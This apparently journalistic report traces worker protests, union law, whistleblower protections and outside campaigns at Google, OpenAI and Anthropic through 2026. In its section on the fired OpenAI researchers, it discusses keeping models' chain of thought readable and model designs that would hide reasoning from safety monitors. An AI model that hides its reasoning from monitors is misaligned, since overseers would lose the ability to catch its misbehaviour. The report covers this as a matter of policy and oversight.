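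The principles restrained Google for a while. In October 2018 it withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it could not be sure the work would fit the principles. It also lacked some of the security certifications the contract required. By December 2022 it was one of four companies sharing the replacement contract, worth up to $9 billion.

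Google also became less tolerant of protest. In April 2024 employees held sit-ins at its offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California, to oppose Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon provide cloud computing and AI to the Israeli government and military. Some reports say Google dismissed 28 people and others say about 50. HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza* explains that Google dismissed about 28 that week and more over the following days. The larger figure comes from the campaign group No Tech for Apartheid. When The Register reported the further dismissals, Google had confirmed them but not the total.

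Google said everyone it dismissed had been directly involved in disruption inside its buildings. Some of the dismissed workers replied that many of them had never entered the offices where the sit-ins took place. They complained to the National Labor Relations Board, the US agency that enforces the law on joint action by employees, but no outcome has become public.

In February 2025 Google removed the pledge on weapons and surveillance from its AI Principles. Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, wrote in a blog post explaining the new version that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. They said companies and governments with shared values should build AI that "supports national security". The current principles include human oversight and alignment with international law and human rights,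 according to Hindustan Times' *Google DeepMind employees resign over Pentagon AI deals, citing ethical concerns*.

The pledge lasted less than seven years. Google had made it alone, in a document it could rewrite at any time, so the employees who had pressed for it had no agreement to enforce.

### The letter and the Pentagon agreement of 2026

In April 2026 more than 600 Google employees signed a letter urging their leadership to stay out of classified military work. This letter was separate from the one that Google and OpenAI staff signed jointly earlier that year. Classified networks have no connection to the public internet, so Google can see little of how the military uses a model there.

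Later that month, Google signed an agreement that lets the Pentagon use Gemini, Google's main family of AI models, on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Engadget's *Google's Pentagon AI deal reportedly drove the DeepMind team to unionize* relays a report of the terms. The Pentagon may not use the models for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control", but Google has no right to control or veto the Pentagon's decisions. Other companies' agreements reportedly contain the same terms, so there is little reason to think Google's staff won the restrictions.

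A Google spokeswoman, Jenn Crider, said the company was proud to support national security as part of a broad group of AI and cloud companies. Alex Turner, a safety researcher at DeepMind, resigned in June. He later wrote that senior managers had insisted Google would not sign such a deal, according to Mint's *Google DeepMind Pentagon AI contract resignations*. If his account is right, those assurances may have weakened opposition when it had the best chance of working.

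Two more researchers, Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori, resigned in October, but the agreement stayed in place. Kirsch told the BBC that Google's oversight was not good enough for the company to deploy AI responsibly in classified settings. Google replied that it checks public-sector contracts against its AI principles and prohibits retaliation against staff who raise concerns, according to Financial Express' *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military*.

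### The union drive in London

Google's British employees had sought union recognition before, for more ordinary workplace reasons. Unite's *Campaign for union recognition at Google launched* cites the 2023 layoffs, repeated reorganisations and concerns about pay. Unite and the Communication Workers Union (CWU) applied jointly to the Central Arbitration Committee, the public body that rules on disputed recognition. The committee published its *CAC Outcome* in November 2025, but six months later Google DeepMind said that neither it nor Google UK had a recognised union.

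The union drive at DeepMind began over military work in February 2025, when Google removed its weapons pledge, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Ask UK Arbitration Body to Trigger Union Ballot* (2026), which summarises a WIRED report. A DeepMind software developer told The National in *Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military* (2026) that hundreds of employees had signed two petitions, that management had ignored both, and that questions at staff meetings got "non-answers".

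In early May 2026 the CWU announced that 98% of its members at DeepMind had voted to seek recognition. The ballot covered only union members. The lab has at least 1,000 employees in London, and without knowing how many had joined, nobody can tell from the 98% how much support the union had among the rest.

The organisers made four demands:

- an end to the use of Google's AI by the Israeli and US militaries
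- the return of the pledge on weapons and surveillance
- an independent body to oversee ethics
- a right for each employee to refuse projects on moral grounds

They also discussed a "research strike", in which staff would stop work that was expected to improve core products such as Gemini.

The unions gave Google ten working days to respond. On 19 May Google refused to recognise them voluntarily but agreed to talks through Acas, the state-funded conciliation service, according to the Communication Workers Union's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026). Google described the request it had refused as one "to bargain collectively on pay, hours and holiday", according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). Compulsory recognition in Britain covers only those subjects, and none of the four demands falls within them.

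The talks failed. John Chadfield, the CWU's national officer for technology, said management had passed the matter to its personnel staff, who treated it as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Google said it had acted in good faith and listened to employees on both sides. On 12 November the two unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee for a ballot.

On 1 December, Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, described the vote as still to come. She gave no date for it and did not say whether the committee had accepted the application. Her article is sympathetic to the organisers and says the union would represent 1,200 staff, while WIRED put the figure at roughly 1,000. In November, Stan (2026) reported in *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* that a different union, Prospect, had also won permission to recruit at those offices. A new law gives unions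 a right to enter workplaces, but that access does not oblige the employer to negotiate.

### How compulsory recognition works in Britain

A union must first ask the employer for recognition. If the employer refuses outright, the union can apply to the Central Arbitration Committee. If the employer offers to negotiate, as Google did, the two sides have 20 working days for talks and can agree to extend that period, according to Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026). If the talks fail, the union can apply to the committee.

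The committee then decides whether to accept the application. Parliament made acceptance easier from 6 April 2026, according to the Central Arbitration Committee's *2025/26 Annual Report* (2026). The union no longer has to show that a majority of the workers it wants to represent would probably support recognition, though it must still show that at least 10% of them are members, which would be about 100 people at DeepMind.

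Next, the two sides agree on the bargaining unit, which is the group of workers the union would represent. If they can't agree, the committee decides. If most of that group are already union members, the union can ask for recognition without a ballot. In the year to March 2026, the committee granted this in 16 cases and held ballots in 11. DeepMind's unions asked for a ballot, which suggests they do not have a majority yet.

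A simple majority of the votes cast now wins. Previously the winning side also needed the support of 40% of the whole bargaining unit. If 500 of 1,000 DeepMind staff voted, 251 votes would be enough today, compared with 400 under the old rule. The organisers hope more than half the staff will vote.

A union can still lose a ballot of all staff. In November 2026, staff at the games developer Rockstar voted 1,163 to 381 against union recognition, on a turnout of 93.2%, according to GamesRadar+'s *Following GTA 6 release, Rockstar workers vote against union recognition deal*. The result at DeepMind may depend on whether staff who care little about military contracts want a union for other reasons, or see the campaign over those contracts as a reason to vote no.

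If the union wins, it and the employer try to agree on a negotiating procedure, and the committee can impose one if they fail. The employer must then follow that procedure when negotiating pay, hours and holidays, but it does not have to accept the union's proposals.

### What a recognised union could do

DeepMind's management argues that staff could not use union recognition to negotiate over which contracts and technologies they work on. This is correct under the statute's default terms. A recognised union could demand talks about the hours people work before a launch, but not about the launch itself or the Pentagon agreement. Google could choose to bargain over more, which is how the organisers hope to win a right to refuse certain work.

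British law presumes that an agreement between an employer and a union is not legally binding unless the parties put in writing that it is. If Google restored the weapons pledge in an ordinary collective agreement, a court probably could not enforce it. The union would have to insist on wording that made the agreement binding, or rely on a strike.

British unions can call a strike without employer recognition. But a union is protected from a lawsuit only if it wins a ballot of its members and the dispute is mainly about matters such as terms of employment or the allocation of work. In 1977 the Court of Appeal stopped a broadcasting union from blocking the BBC's transmission of a football final to South Africa, then under apartheid, ruling that this was not a trade dispute. Lord Denning suggested that it might have been one if the union had first asked for a contract term allowing its members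 to refuse such broadcasts.

DeepMind's organisers have asked for almost exactly such a term, a right to refuse military projects. A strike for that right would therefore have a stronger legal basis than a strike to make Google cancel a contract. If enough employees used the right, Google might struggle to staff the work, though it could assign it to employees elsewhere, as DeepMind has about a dozen offices in North America and Europe.

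Employees would also lose less from a research strike than from resigning. Their loss, *k*, is lower because strikers give up some pay but keep their jobs and unvested shares, so the threat is easier to believe. But the company's loss, *L*, is lower too, because a strike would mainly damage later models. Liguori, who took part in the union drive before she resigned, argues that models such as Gemini need continuous maintenance and that the labs could not withstand strikes, though she also said staff were not close to one. Union recognition would add regular meetings and an organisation able to coordinate action, but members' leverage over contracts or releases would still come mostly from the work they were prepared to stop.

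### Why the petition worked in 2018 and failed in 2026

The 2026 petition was weaker than the 2018 one, partly because far fewer employees signed it. In 2018, Google's parent company, Alphabet, had about 85,000 employees, so 3,000 signatures represented roughly 3.5% of them. By 2026 it had around 190,000, and 600 signatures represented about 0.3%. Something must also have kept more employees from signing.

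Current and former employees told Nolan that cost-cutting, layoffs and spending on AI had weakened their bargaining power. This explanation is plausible for Google as a whole but fits DeepMind poorly. According to Steinhorn, DeepMind has had no layoffs in years and worries about losing researchers, whom it cannot easily replace. So although a weak labour market may explain why a typical Google engineer did not sign, it does not explain why Google paid so little attention to the AI researchers who did.

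Fear of retaliation could also have reduced the number of signatures. Google had dismissed protesters in 2024, and Liguori told the BBC that people were scared of harming their careers. But signing a letter is much less risky than occupying an office, and no evidence has emerged that Google punished the 2026 signatories. Some employees also disagreed with the petition. Liguori told The Intercept that many colleagues accept the argument that Western countries must defend themselves against Russia and China.

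Google had rivals willing to take the work in both 2018 and 2026. Palantir took over much of Maven, and in 2026 OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon all agreed to similar contracts. Willing rivals alone therefore cannot explain why Google acted differently in 2026. They probably mattered more that year because Google was by then competing with most of those five companies to sell the same kind of general-purpose model.

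The money directly at stake may not have changed much either. Alphabet's revenue was about $111 billion in 2017, so even the $250 million a year mentioned in the Maven emails would have added less than 0.25 per cent. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Google an AI contract worth up to $200 million. If the classified work is of a similar size, the revenue alone is a weak reason for Google to defy employees it would struggle to replace.

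However, the cost of conceding, *C*, was much higher in 2026 because refusing the Pentagon had become riskier. Anthropic was the only leading lab to refuse such terms, and the Pentagon ordered the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products. A similar order against Google could have cost it far more business than one agreement. Donald Trump was president in both 2018 and 2026, so the difference was in how his government treated a company that refused, not in which party held power.

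This is the best single explanation for why Google signed in April 2026, but it leaves out that Google had removed its weapons pledge more than a year earlier and had been rebuilding its military business since at least 2022. Its executives already wanted the work when the Pentagon made refusal dangerous. The threat to Anthropic probably made them more determined, and even a petition as large as the one in 2018 might have failed.

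Google still gives in to publicity when it loses little by doing so. On 21 October 2026 Liguori and Kirsch revealed that their contracts with DeepMind barred them for life from criticising the company. Nine days later an executive told staff that Google would not enforce the clause against people who leave, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*. By 3 November Google had stopped including the restriction on former employees in new contracts, but had not removed it from existing ones.

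## OpenAI's exit agreements and the protection of staff who speak out

In October 2026, two Google DeepMind researchers revealed a lifetime ban on criticism that resembled one OpenAI had dropped in May 2024. Both were non-disparagement clauses, contract terms that forbid present or former employees to criticise the company. OpenAI's was unusually harsh because departing employees who refused to sign it could lose shares they had already earned.

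### Six days in May 2024

Vox reporter Kelsey Piper made the agreements public on 17 May 2024. She wrote that they barred former employees from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives and from acknowledging that the agreements existed (quoted in Willison, 2024). Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the agreement, could lose all their vested (already earned) shares, which were probably worth millions of dollars.

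OpenAI could silence people this way without taking anyone's shares. Suppose a researcher leaves with $2 million in vested shares and thinks there is a one-in-four chance that OpenAI will cancel them if she criticises it. Speaking out would cost her an expected $500,000. Because nobody who had signed could mention the clause, current staff had little chance to learn of it and object. Bachrach and Baratz had described this kind of power.

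Altman replied on Saturday 18 May that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and never would, and that he had not known about the provision, according to Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. His reply addressed the shares but did not release former staff as a group from their promise to stay silent.

On 22 May, Vox published a second report, based on leaked company documents. Gizmodo noted that Altman and other senior executives had signed papers that put departing employees' shares at risk. In a letter quoted by the blogger Hasnain, Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told departing employees to sign a release within 60 days if they wanted to keep their vested shares.

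The next day, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it would not cancel their vested shares, whether or not they had signed, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). It also removed the non-disparagement clause from future exit papers and released former staff from it, unless the clause also bound OpenAI. Kwon apologised.

The affair took six days, and no regulator had given an order and no staff had announced a strike, so the effect of publicity is unusually easy to isolate. The main rival explanation is Kwon's statement to employees that his team had noticed the provision about a month earlier and had been working on a fix. If that is true, OpenAI would have changed something anyway. But the provision dated from 2019, and OpenAI announced the general release only after the documents had cast doubt on its executives' account. Publicity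 almost certainly determined the date, and probably made the release broader.

Google's lifetime clause followed a similar course two years later. Management at both companies kept the practice while it was secret and backed down soon after it became public.

OpenAI lost little by making this concession, however. It gave up a threat that it said it had never carried out, while further coverage could have put off the researchers it wanted to hire. It would lose far more by delaying a launch, so the affair is weak evidence of whether newspapers can stop a release.

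Some former staff have since criticised the company openly. In April 2025 twelve of them filed a brief in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, according to Fortune (2025). One of them, Todor Markov, who had moved to Anthropic, accused Altman of lying to employees about how much he knew about the exit agreements.

### A Right to Warn

Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, two of OpenAI's best-known safety researchers and the leaders of its Superalignment Team, resigned in the same week as the first Vox report. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team was short of computing power, although OpenAI had promised it 20% of the company's total. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* counted eight people known for their safety concerns who had recently left, including two whom OpenAI had reportedly fired for leaking. OpenAI responded to the resignations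 by closing the team and moving its work into other groups.

This fits Hirschman's warning that the people who care most about a problem may be the first to leave. But people who have left can speak more freely, if their contracts allow it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who resigned in April, said he had given up his shares so that he could criticise OpenAI. He then helped organise *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter of 4 June 2024.

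Thirteen people signed it. Eleven came from OpenAI (four current employees and seven former ones) and two from Google DeepMind (one current, one former). The Decoder also lists Anthropic among the employers, probably because the current DeepMind employee, Neel Nanda, had worked there. All four current OpenAI employees signed anonymously, so Nanda was the only current employee of either lab who signed by name.

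The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal about their systems' dangers and have only weak duties to tell governments. Ordinary whistleblower law was little help, they wrote, because it protects people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks they feared were not yet regulated. They asked AI companies to accept four principles:

- no contracts that forbid criticism about risks, and no retaliation through vested shares or other earned benefits
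- a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation
- freedom to raise concerns with those bodies and with the public, as long as trade secrets stay protected
- no retaliation against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed

OpenAI had already met most of the demand about contracts. It had a hotline for anonymous reports, but a company-run hotline falls short of a verifiable channel that also reaches regulators and outside experts. On open criticism, a spokeswoman agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial", according to Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*. OpenAI did not promise to protect staff who publish confidential information.

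In October 2024 Anthropic wrote into its safety policy that it would not use non-disparagement terms to discourage staff from raising safety concerns in public. The policy also let staff report breaches of it anonymously within the company. Google says it prohibits retaliation against staff who raise concerns, but it kept its lifetime clause until 2026. Neither company appears to have accepted the demand about confidential information, which would have reduced their control the most.

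The letter contained few specifics. Platformer pointed out that Kokotajlo's only concrete complaint in the accompanying New York Times article concerned Microsoft. He said some employees believed the company had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing, which Microsoft denied at the time. Platformer suggested that the signatories gave so little detail because their agreements forbade them to say more. Readers therefore had to decide whether to trust the signatories without seeing the evidence, and many probably relied on what they already thought about AI risk.

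### How the demands moved into law

Legislators took up the signatories' point that a danger can be serious without being illegal. In 2024, California's legislature passed protections for AI staff as part of a wider safety bill, SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, put new protections into SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which Newsom signed in September 2025.

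In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that the company's exit agreements could deter staff from warning regulators. Senator Chuck Grassley took up their case and introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. The European Union instead extended its general whistleblower directive of 2019 to cover breaches of its AI Act.

| | California's SB 53 | EU whistleblower directive | US AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
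|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Covers breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026 | Pending in Congress |
| Who is covered | Employees of frontier developers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former workers, contractors, job applicants and others who learn of a breach through work | Current and former employees and independent contractors of AI companies |
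| What they may report | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the Act | Breaches of the AI Act | Security weaknesses, breaches of federal law on AI, or a failure to respond properly to a specific danger |
| To whom | California's attorney general, federal authorities, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate | The employer or the authorities, and in some cases the public | Federal authorities, Congress or a manager |

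SB 53 comes closest to meeting the letter's demand for an anonymous channel. It requires the largest developers to run an internal one and to give the person who reported a problem monthly updates on the investigation. But the law protects a narrow group. It may not cover an engineer who trains models but has no safety duties, or a safety researcher who reports a danger below the law's threshold for catastrophe (more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage).

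European law covers many more people, and it is the only one of the three that can protect someone who goes to the press. That person must usually have first reported to the authorities without getting a proper response, or have good reason to believe that the public is in imminent danger. Since November 2025, the EU's AI Office, which supervises the largest models, has run an anonymous reporting channel. Someone in San Francisco can use the channel, but probably could not rely on European law to challenge a dismissal there.

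The federal bill would cover former staff and contractors and allow six years for a claim, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Grassley tried in late September 2026 to pass it by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. Democrats will then control both chambers, but they would have to introduce a new bill.

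Congress could also weaken the state protections. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes a draft federal bill that would override state laws on AI model development for three years. The final wording would determine whether the bill overrides SB 53's employment rules. One of the draft's two sponsors, Representative Jay Obernolte, also supports the whistleblower bill.

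### Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic

On 7 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had researched AI training at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, announced his resignation on social media. He wrote that AI companies were "gambling with our lives" and that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly. He thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped how much was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were locked in a race.

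Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, reported that two current Anthropic employees backed parts of the researcher's account under their own names. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science (research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He also said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that senior employees were the most worried and that companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible rivals.

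Their support mattered because outsiders could otherwise have dismissed Coxon as one unhappy employee. It also shows how much current Anthropic staff could say under their own names, a risk that none of the current OpenAI employees who signed the 2024 letter took. But Coxon, Hubinger and Marks mostly disclosed their beliefs, and did not publish test results or internal messages that would let readers judge whether a particular model was safe to release.

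Coxon had little need for whistleblower law, since he resigned from Anthropic rather than being dismissed. It would have given him little help anyway, because SB 53 does not cover statements to the public and the federal bill would not either.

### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

On 1 October The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, said the company seemed to be "firing whistleblowers", according to Common Dreams.

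All three had pressed OpenAI on safety. Wang had signed the July 2026 staff letter calling for slower development, which a later section covers. Balesni and Korbak wanted companies to keep their models' chain of thought readable. This is the working a model writes out before it answers, and researchers use it to catch misbehaviour. The three said they had warned colleagues about new designs that might make models more capable while hiding more of this working. Korbak was also OpenAI's technical contact for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems and had investigated the attack on Hugging Face.

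According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carries a later Wall Street Journal article, the inquiry followed a 1 September news story about the design of OpenAI's Astra model. OpenAI's investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher, of leaking the information. They asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their Signal chats with him to delete messages automatically. OpenAI fired the three a week later. Greenblatt denies being the source, and the three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company.

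The two sides also disagree about the reasons. Korbak says OpenAI told him, only orally and without details, that he had lost his job over how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni says he heard that he had spoken too much to outside safety groups. Wang says OpenAI accused her of repeatedly reading an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove her access nearly a year earlier, then opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the access itself was not the problem.

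In a statement printed in full in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), OpenAI said the three researchers it had fired had broken clear rules on sensitive information, and that its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond anything the researchers had described. It denied ever firing anyone for raising concerns. OpenAI told NPR that each of the three had violated policies more than once, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

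Outsiders cannot yet tell which account is right because OpenAI has not said what information it says the three mishandled, though employers often have legal reasons to keep such details private. OpenAI's record also makes many observers doubt its account. In April 2024 it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

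There is some evidence against the simplest version of the retaliation charge, that OpenAI fired the researchers for criticising it publicly. Zvi recalls in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that Korbak had written publicly that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and glad that he was allowed to say so, so OpenAI had evidently tolerated open criticism from him. Balesni and Korbak say that what OpenAI told them at their dismissal concerned contact with outsiders. The dispute is therefore mainly about whether that contact went beyond what OpenAI had authorised.

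Colleagues may become less willing to speak out, whatever the truth is. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to outside groups or raise safety concerns. In a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, the three asked the company to clarify how staff may work with outside groups. They also asked it to keep its promise to embed outside evaluators and to keep its models monitorable. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with their recommendations. Later in October, it announced that METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, had taken part in a pilot inside the company. However, METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings METR could share.

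SB 53 could cover part of their case if they worked in California. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, so they probably count as employees who deal with critical safety incidents. They might be protected for warning managers if they had reasonable cause to believe there was a specific and substantial danger, but a general worry about future designs might not be enough. If they could show that protected warnings contributed to their dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. A serious breach of its information rules could be such evidence.

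Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill protects their conversations with METR and Greenblatt, because neither covers reports to a private non-profit. The EU directive would apply only if the employees worked in Europe. This is a large gap now that labs have promised to admit outside evaluators. Evaluators depend on staff to show them the right logs and admit what went wrong, and American whistleblower law gives staff little protection for doing so.

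### Secrets that protect security and secrets that hide risk

AI labs have good reasons to guard some information. Someone who stole a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, could run the model without the developer's safeguards. The Free Press Journal reports that weeks before the dismissals, police arrested a man for allegedly bugging OpenAI's meeting rooms. In late September two senators introduced a bill that would require the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers to report how they vet staff and prevent theft, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026). If the bill passed, companies would have another reason to watch their employees' outside contacts.

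An outsider judging a release needs other information, such as which tests the company ran, their results, and which warnings managers overruled. Publishing this would seldom help a thief. *A Right to Warn* accepts much of this distinction. Its signatories agreed to protect trade secrets and to use internal channels first, once companies had adequate ones.

The distinction is hardest to apply to a model's architecture, or internal design. The architecture is among a lab's most valuable secrets, but it can also determine whether anyone can read the model's reasoning. Anthropic's agreement with METR gives evaluators access much like an employee's but excludes information about architectures, because Anthropic considers that information especially likely to leak. The evaluators can study how a finished model behaves, but they might not learn that a planned one will be harder to monitor.

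A company could publish how a design affects monitoring without publishing the design itself. It might report that its monitor caught 90 of 100 planted violations in the old model and only 55 in the new one. That would tell outsiders what they most need to know before a release. There would still be a risk, because rivals would learn that a less readable design was worth trying. After the story about Astra, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said he was worried about starting an industry-wide race to build models that nobody can monitor.

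Informal channels are a poor substitute for such reporting. Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice, and they protect secrets if someone steals a phone. But they also destroy evidence that might have cleared the researchers or supported OpenAI's case. Written rules on what staff may tell evaluators, with a record of what they said, would protect both the researchers and OpenAI better.

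### Who acts on the information

The New York Times reported that, months before the Hugging Face attack, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, reported that twenty House Democrats, led by Casar, repeated this account in a letter to Altman on 29 October. If the account is right, the two employees knew about the problem early enough but could not change the decision.

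Once the warning was public, the lawmakers complained that OpenAI had left it out of its reply to an earlier letter. They also asked Altman to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information, and to keep OpenAI's most capable models paused until independent oversight was in place. They wanted answers by 13 November but, as members of the minority, could not compel him to give any.

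That will change in January, when Democratic committee chairs in the House will be able to issue subpoenas. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Democrats won the House on 3 November with at least 259 seats. The employees' warning will be no more alarming than it was before the attack, but OpenAI will find it much harder to ignore. Kokotajlo was in a similar position in 2024. He gained the freedom to criticise OpenAI by giving up his shares, but the company changed its contracts only after a reporter had published them and it had to protect its reputation with staff and recruits.

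## Campaigns by outsiders: the 2023 pause letter and Google's late safety report

Outside campaigners rely on publicity and persuasion because they usually have nothing to withhold, whereas employees can withhold their labour and lawmakers with a majority can issue subpoenas. In 2023 thousands of people signed an open letter asking AI labs to stop training more powerful models for six months, but no lab did. In 2025 British campaigners accused Google of releasing a model without the safety report it had promised. Google had published a report before their protest began, but the company later revealed more about who had tested the model.

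### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute is an American non-profit that campaigns against the dangers of AI. In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signatories called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every important developer. If the labs would not agree quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

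The signatories wanted labs and independent experts to use the pause to write shared safety rules that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". They also wanted new regulators, outside audits and legal liability for harm caused by AI. They quoted OpenAI's statement that independent review before training might become important "at some point", and said that point had come.

When Fortune (2023) reported on the letter, it had more than 1,100 signatories, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known AI researchers, also signed, as did three researchers at DeepMind, according to The Decoder. By August 2026 the letter had 31,810 signatories.

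OpenAI's Sam Altman said the letter lacked "most technical nuance about where we need the pause". He added that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. At a Senate hearing on 16 May 2023, Senator Josh Hawley asked him whether he would pause for six months. Altman replied that OpenAI had no plans to begin training GPT-5 in that period, but he disagreed with the letter's approach and preferred audits and safety standards.

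Altman described this schedule as OpenAI's existing plan and rejected the reasoning behind the pause, so it was not a concession. Other developers openly continued developing AI. Google announced in May that it was training Gemini, its next family of models, and Musk founded xAI in the same year that he signed the letter.

A year after the letter, the institute's co-founder, Aguirre (2024), acknowledged in *The Pause Letter* that AI companies "have not paused" and had, if anything, sped up. His admission is credible because a campaigner would rather report a success. The Decoder also concluded that the letter had no effect on the industry's pace.

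### What politicians discussed afterwards

In *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), the Future of Life Institute claimed that the letter "kicked off the global conversation about AI risk". The Senate hearing is the best evidence that the letter helped set the agenda. Hawley put the letter's demand to Altman, whose company had built GPT-4, and Gary Marcus, a psychologist who had signed the letter, testified beside Altman.

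The evidence from later government action is weaker. Aguirre points to President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023, which told developers to share safety test results with the government, and to the first global AI Safety Summit, held in Britain that November. Both dealt with testing and oversight, which the signatories had requested, but no government imposed a pause. He also lists the European Union's AI Act, but the European Commission had proposed that law in 2021.

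ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched in November 2022, is an obvious rival explanation. Politicians would probably have turned to AI in 2023 without the letter. Opinion polls cannot separate the two causes. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023, a period that includes both the letter and ChatGPT's rapid spread.

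The letter probably gave politicians a specific proposal to discuss when they were already becoming interested in AI. Some critics, including Timnit Gebru, a researcher known for her work on bias in AI, argued that it drew attention to science-fiction scenarios and away from the harm that AI was already doing.

AI companies were willing to share concerns about AI's risks as long as they did not have to stop developing it. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but it did not commit them to any specific action.

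### The 2025 statement on superintelligence

On 22 October 2025 the institute published a second appeal, this time for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until there was broad scientific agreement that the technology would be safe and controllable, and strong public support for building it. More than 700 people signed at first, according to AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025), and 134,015 had signed by August 2026.

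The organisers looked for support beyond the usual critics of technology. Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'* describes the signatures of Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, two conservative commentators, as part of an attempt to appeal to President Donald Trump's supporters. Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, also signed.

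Alongside the statement, the institute released a poll of Americans. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) reports that 64% thought superintelligence should not be developed until scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable, 73% wanted robust regulation, and 5% supported the current unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The poll does not establish this, because people who did not choose the status quo may have been unsure or may have wanted only modest rules.

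Such polls are also a poor measure of how much people care. Someone can want slower development and still pay for ChatGPT every month, so the company loses no revenue from them by ignoring their opinion. Broader concern about AI has not kept rising either. In Pew's 2025 survey, 50% of Americans were more concerned than excited, about the same as in 2023.

The campaign gained allies in Congress. In September 2026 the institute held a Pro-Human Assembly in Washington. The scheduled speakers included Democratic and Republican members of Congress, Bannon, and the president of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, according to Common Dreams' *'End the AI Arms Race,' Casar Says at Pro-Human Assembly* (2026).

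Eight days later, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence. It would also pause the development of the most advanced AI until a new federal department writes safety rules, and developers would then need federal approval to deploy such systems. The Associated Press's *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* reports that several current employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind.

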